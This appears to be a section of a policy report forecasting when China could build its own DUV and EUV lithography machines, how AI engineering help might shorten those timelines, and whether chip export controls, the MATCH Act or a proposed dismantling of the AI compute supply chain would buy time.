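The DUV dates may also be too late because the 11 years partly reflect how fast the whole industry moved from node to node. TSMC worked through several larger nodes before reaching 7 nm in 2018. SMIC already has a 7 nm process that runs on imported machines, so a Chinese machine would only have to fit into it.

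The forecast gives the mid-2030s as the date for 7 nm production at scale, and it already took into account a report that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production of 28 nm machines in 2027. News reports that seemed to contradict it appeared within weeks, in July 2026, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts it with the start of DUV production in Shanghai. If Aishengna is a year ahead of Yuliangsheng's plan, the product-level range moves to about 2032–2035. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that stay accurate over thousands of wafers.

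ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His prediction is compatible with this forecast, because ASML's own EUV machines could be described as pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

AI Futures Project gives several reasons why China might beat its dates:

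- Chinese hackers have broken into ASML's systems, and Chinese companies have hired its staff.
- Engineers can take apart the DUV machines that China has imported and use foreign parts while domestic suppliers catch up.
- A national chip fund is looking to invest $48 billion, with lithography as an explicit target, so suppliers can do research before they have a business case.
- China might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, while early demand for ASML's was in the tens.

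The main reason for a later date is that China has weaker partners and suppliers than ASML had. ASML developed EUV with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also invested in the company. SMIC's yearly revenue is about $8 billion, compared with TSMC's $122 billion, and SMIC's engineers might find it harder to tell whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another production step. Chinese firms have barely begun work on the light-sensitive coatings for EUV, and supply less than 1% of those for ordinary DUV. Export controls on etching and inspection tools could leave China without a production line good enough to test an EUV machine on.

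### How AI would change the dates

AI Futures Project expects AI to help with simulation, automated laboratories and the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine. It doesn't estimate how much AI will help, which it calls a large source of uncertainty, and nobody appears to have published an estimate since.

If the 12-year gap for EUV runs from 2025 to 2037, seven years of work would remain at the start of 2030. If AI then doubled the pace, that work would take three and a half years, and China would close the gap in mid-2033. At five times the pace, it would take 1.4 years, and China would close the gap in mid-2031.

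Such speed-ups may be hard to achieve. In the earlier calculation for chip factories, if thinking was 40% of the work, making it ten times faster sped up the whole project only 1.56-fold. The table applies all three assumptions to the forecast's earliest and latest dates.

| Milestone | Without AI | Twice the pace from 2030 | Five times the pace | 40% thinking, done ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
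| 7 nm DUV, earliest | 2032 | 2031 | mid-2030 | early 2031 |
| 7 nm DUV, latest | 2038 | 2034 | late 2031 | early 2035 |
| 5 nm EUV, earliest | 2037 | mid-2033 | mid-2031 | mid-2034 |
| 5 nm EUV, latest | 2044 | 2037 | late 2032 | end of 2038 |

ASML began shipping its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, Samsung and TSMC put it into commercial use in 2019, and 5 nm production followed in 2020. If China also needs three years for this stage and AI can't shorten it, AI can only speed up the four years before it. The EUV date is then 2035 if AI doubles the pace of that earlier work, and late 2033 if AI makes it five times as fast. AI would probably shorten the last stage somewhat by choosing better tests, but meeting a mid-2031 date would require a completely new kind of machine to reach large-scale production within 17 months.

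Thinking could make up a smaller share of China's work than it did of ASML's, because ASML had to find out which approach would work and Chinese engineers can look that up. More of their remaining work is polishing mirrors, building parts to a consistent standard and running wafers. Knowing the approach shortens the project, but it also leaves less of the work that AI does best. China could avoid this by using AI to design a machine that is easier to build than ASML's, though it would then have to find out for itself what doesn't work in the new design.

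Production also can't start until the slowest component is ready. If AI helped China finish the light source in 2031 but the mirrors only in 2035, production would start after 2035. A team can work on many components in parallel, but AI Futures Project leaves open how much this would help.

### Getting access to the AI

The calculation assumes that China has AIs that are capable engineers in 2030. A country short of chips could train such an AI itself, rent one from abroad, copy one, or download an open model, whose trained parameters anyone can use.

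Training such an AI is more feasible for China than its shortage of chips suggests. Suppose China's largest training runs are 50 to 100 times smaller than the American ones, in line with IAPS's estimate of its chip production, but both grow at the same rate and use equally good algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the formula for closing a compute gap implies that China would reach the same effective compute 1.4 to 1.7 years after the US. If compute growth slows to 1.55-fold, the delay is 2.5 to 3 years. Imported chips would shorten the delay, because the IAPS figure covers only domestic production, but algorithms seem to improve faster for the largest training runs, which would lengthen it.

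Renting a foreign company's AI model avoids the delay, but it requires the company's permission, and a Chinese fab would have to send its process data to the company's servers. The company could also refuse to help with lithography, although it might struggle to recognise the work if a customer split it into ordinary programming and physics problems. Copying a model can mean stealing its parameters or training a new model on its answers. Training on answers tends to reproduce the skills that show up in them, which may not include the ability to carry out long engineering projects.

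Open models suit a fab best because the fab can run them on its own computers and train them further on its own records. They also weaken controls on training compute. In the EUV calculation, each year's delay in getting capable AI delays EUV production by half a year if the AI doubles the pace of work, and by 0.8 years if it multiplies the pace by five. Waiting three years to train its own model would therefore delay China's EUV production by 1.5 to 2.4 years. The delay would be only three to five months if China could download an equally capable open model six months after the leading companies finished theirs.

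That result depends on someone continuing to release such models. A company that trained an AI capable of designing chip factories might keep it private for commercial or safety reasons. If the best open models came from Chinese companies, chip controls would slow those companies too, so the lag would grow.

Running the AI also takes chips, but a lithography project needs relatively few. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will gain about 30 million H100 equivalents. China's production, at 1–2% of that, would be 300,000 to 600,000. If each AI engineer needed ten H100 equivalents, a number chosen only for illustration, a tenth of China's yearly production could run 3,000 to 6,000 AI engineers around the clock. By comparison, the EUV prototype project reportedly has around 100 recent graduates reverse-engineering components. A government that gave lithography priority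 could probably run enough AI, and would run short of test machines and wafers before it ran short of chips for the AI.

### Whether controls buy enough time

The case for export controls is strong for the next few years. Even if AI makes progress five times faster from 2030, the forecast's earliest date for EUV is mid-2031, and its more realistic dates are 2033 or later. Until then, the United States and its allies would have far more chips. That matters even if everyone has equally good models, because a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies. If those copies speed up AI research, a lead of two or three years could become much larger.

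Some people think chip policy matters less than this suggests. They argue that if AI becomes transformative soon, a fab planned today will open too late to affect the outcome. If progress is gradual, the technology will spread, and the countries that use AI well will gain more than the ones that make the chips. They also argue that whoever pays most will get access to chips, through smuggling or rented data centres.

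That argument is stronger against subsidies for new fabs than against export controls. Roughly the next ten years lie between "too soon to matter" and "slow enough to spread", and most of the dates in this section fall in that period. A ban on selling chips can affect AI models within about two years and a ban on selling machines within about five, so both can matter in that time. The controls don't have to stop smuggling completely, since higher prices and fewer chips already reduce what China can train and run. But the value of a chip advantage also depends on whether companies sell access to their AI abroad, which export controls on machines don't determine.

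Export controls also give Chinese toolmakers customers they used to lack. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the main effect of the controls has been to speed up the use of Chinese equipment. Some of this would have happened anyway, because China had wanted its own chip industry for decades. But a fab that can't buy from abroad has a much better reason to help a local toolmaker fix its machines, and an AI engineer would also learn from the records of that work.

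The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in December 2026, would test this argument on lithography. It would block sales of most of the DUV machines China can still buy and end servicing of those already in the country. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers DUV machines the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. Huawei's processors depend on these machines, and the Chinese replacements are still in testing.

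Hindustan Times argues that the bill would harm Western toolmakers and do little to slow China. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines, Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Lost sales would also reduce the research budgets that keep Western firms ahead.

Both sides may be right about different periods. Ending service would probably reduce China's chip output within a year or two, because complex machines need spare parts. The extra data and skilled staff would help Aishengna later, and AI would make the data more valuable. If capable AI engineers arrive around 2030, a ban in 2027 would reduce China's chip output before 2030 but leave its toolmaker better prepared afterwards. Someone who thinks the next few years will be decisive would therefore have reason to support the ban, while someone who expects the competition to last into the 2040s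 would have reason to oppose it.

### Dismantling the supply chain

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger proposes that governments get rid of all advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The United States and China would agree to this first, with ways to check that each was complying, and other countries would follow. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back any chips not yet accounted for. They might also have to monitor people who used to work in the industry, so that nobody secretly restarted production.

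Krueger thinks the alternatives to his plan are worse. If AI becomes dangerous and also cheap to build, governments may resort to mass surveillance to stop people building it, or bomb data centres after a disaster. He argues that his plan is practical because so few companies matter, and nearly all of them are in the United States or allied countries. He expects consumers to lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved lately. But TSMC also makes chips for phones, and a reader asked whether it would have to close entirely. Krueger doesn't answer this in the post, though it makes a big difference to how much people would lose.

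Krueger acknowledges that the plan becomes less effective with time, as chip technology spreads and open models improve. An alternative supply chain in China would be a large part of that spread. The agreement would already have to cover more than 300 DUV machines in Chinese fabs. Domestic machines would add to these, and inspectors would have fewer records to check for them because no foreign company would have sold or serviced them.

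Better algorithms would also make any chips that inspectors missed more dangerous. If 1% of the world's AI chips stayed hidden and algorithms improved threefold a year, those chips could do as much useful training after about four years as the whole stock could at the start. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly without chips for large experiments, but researchers could still publish ideas and test them on small computers.
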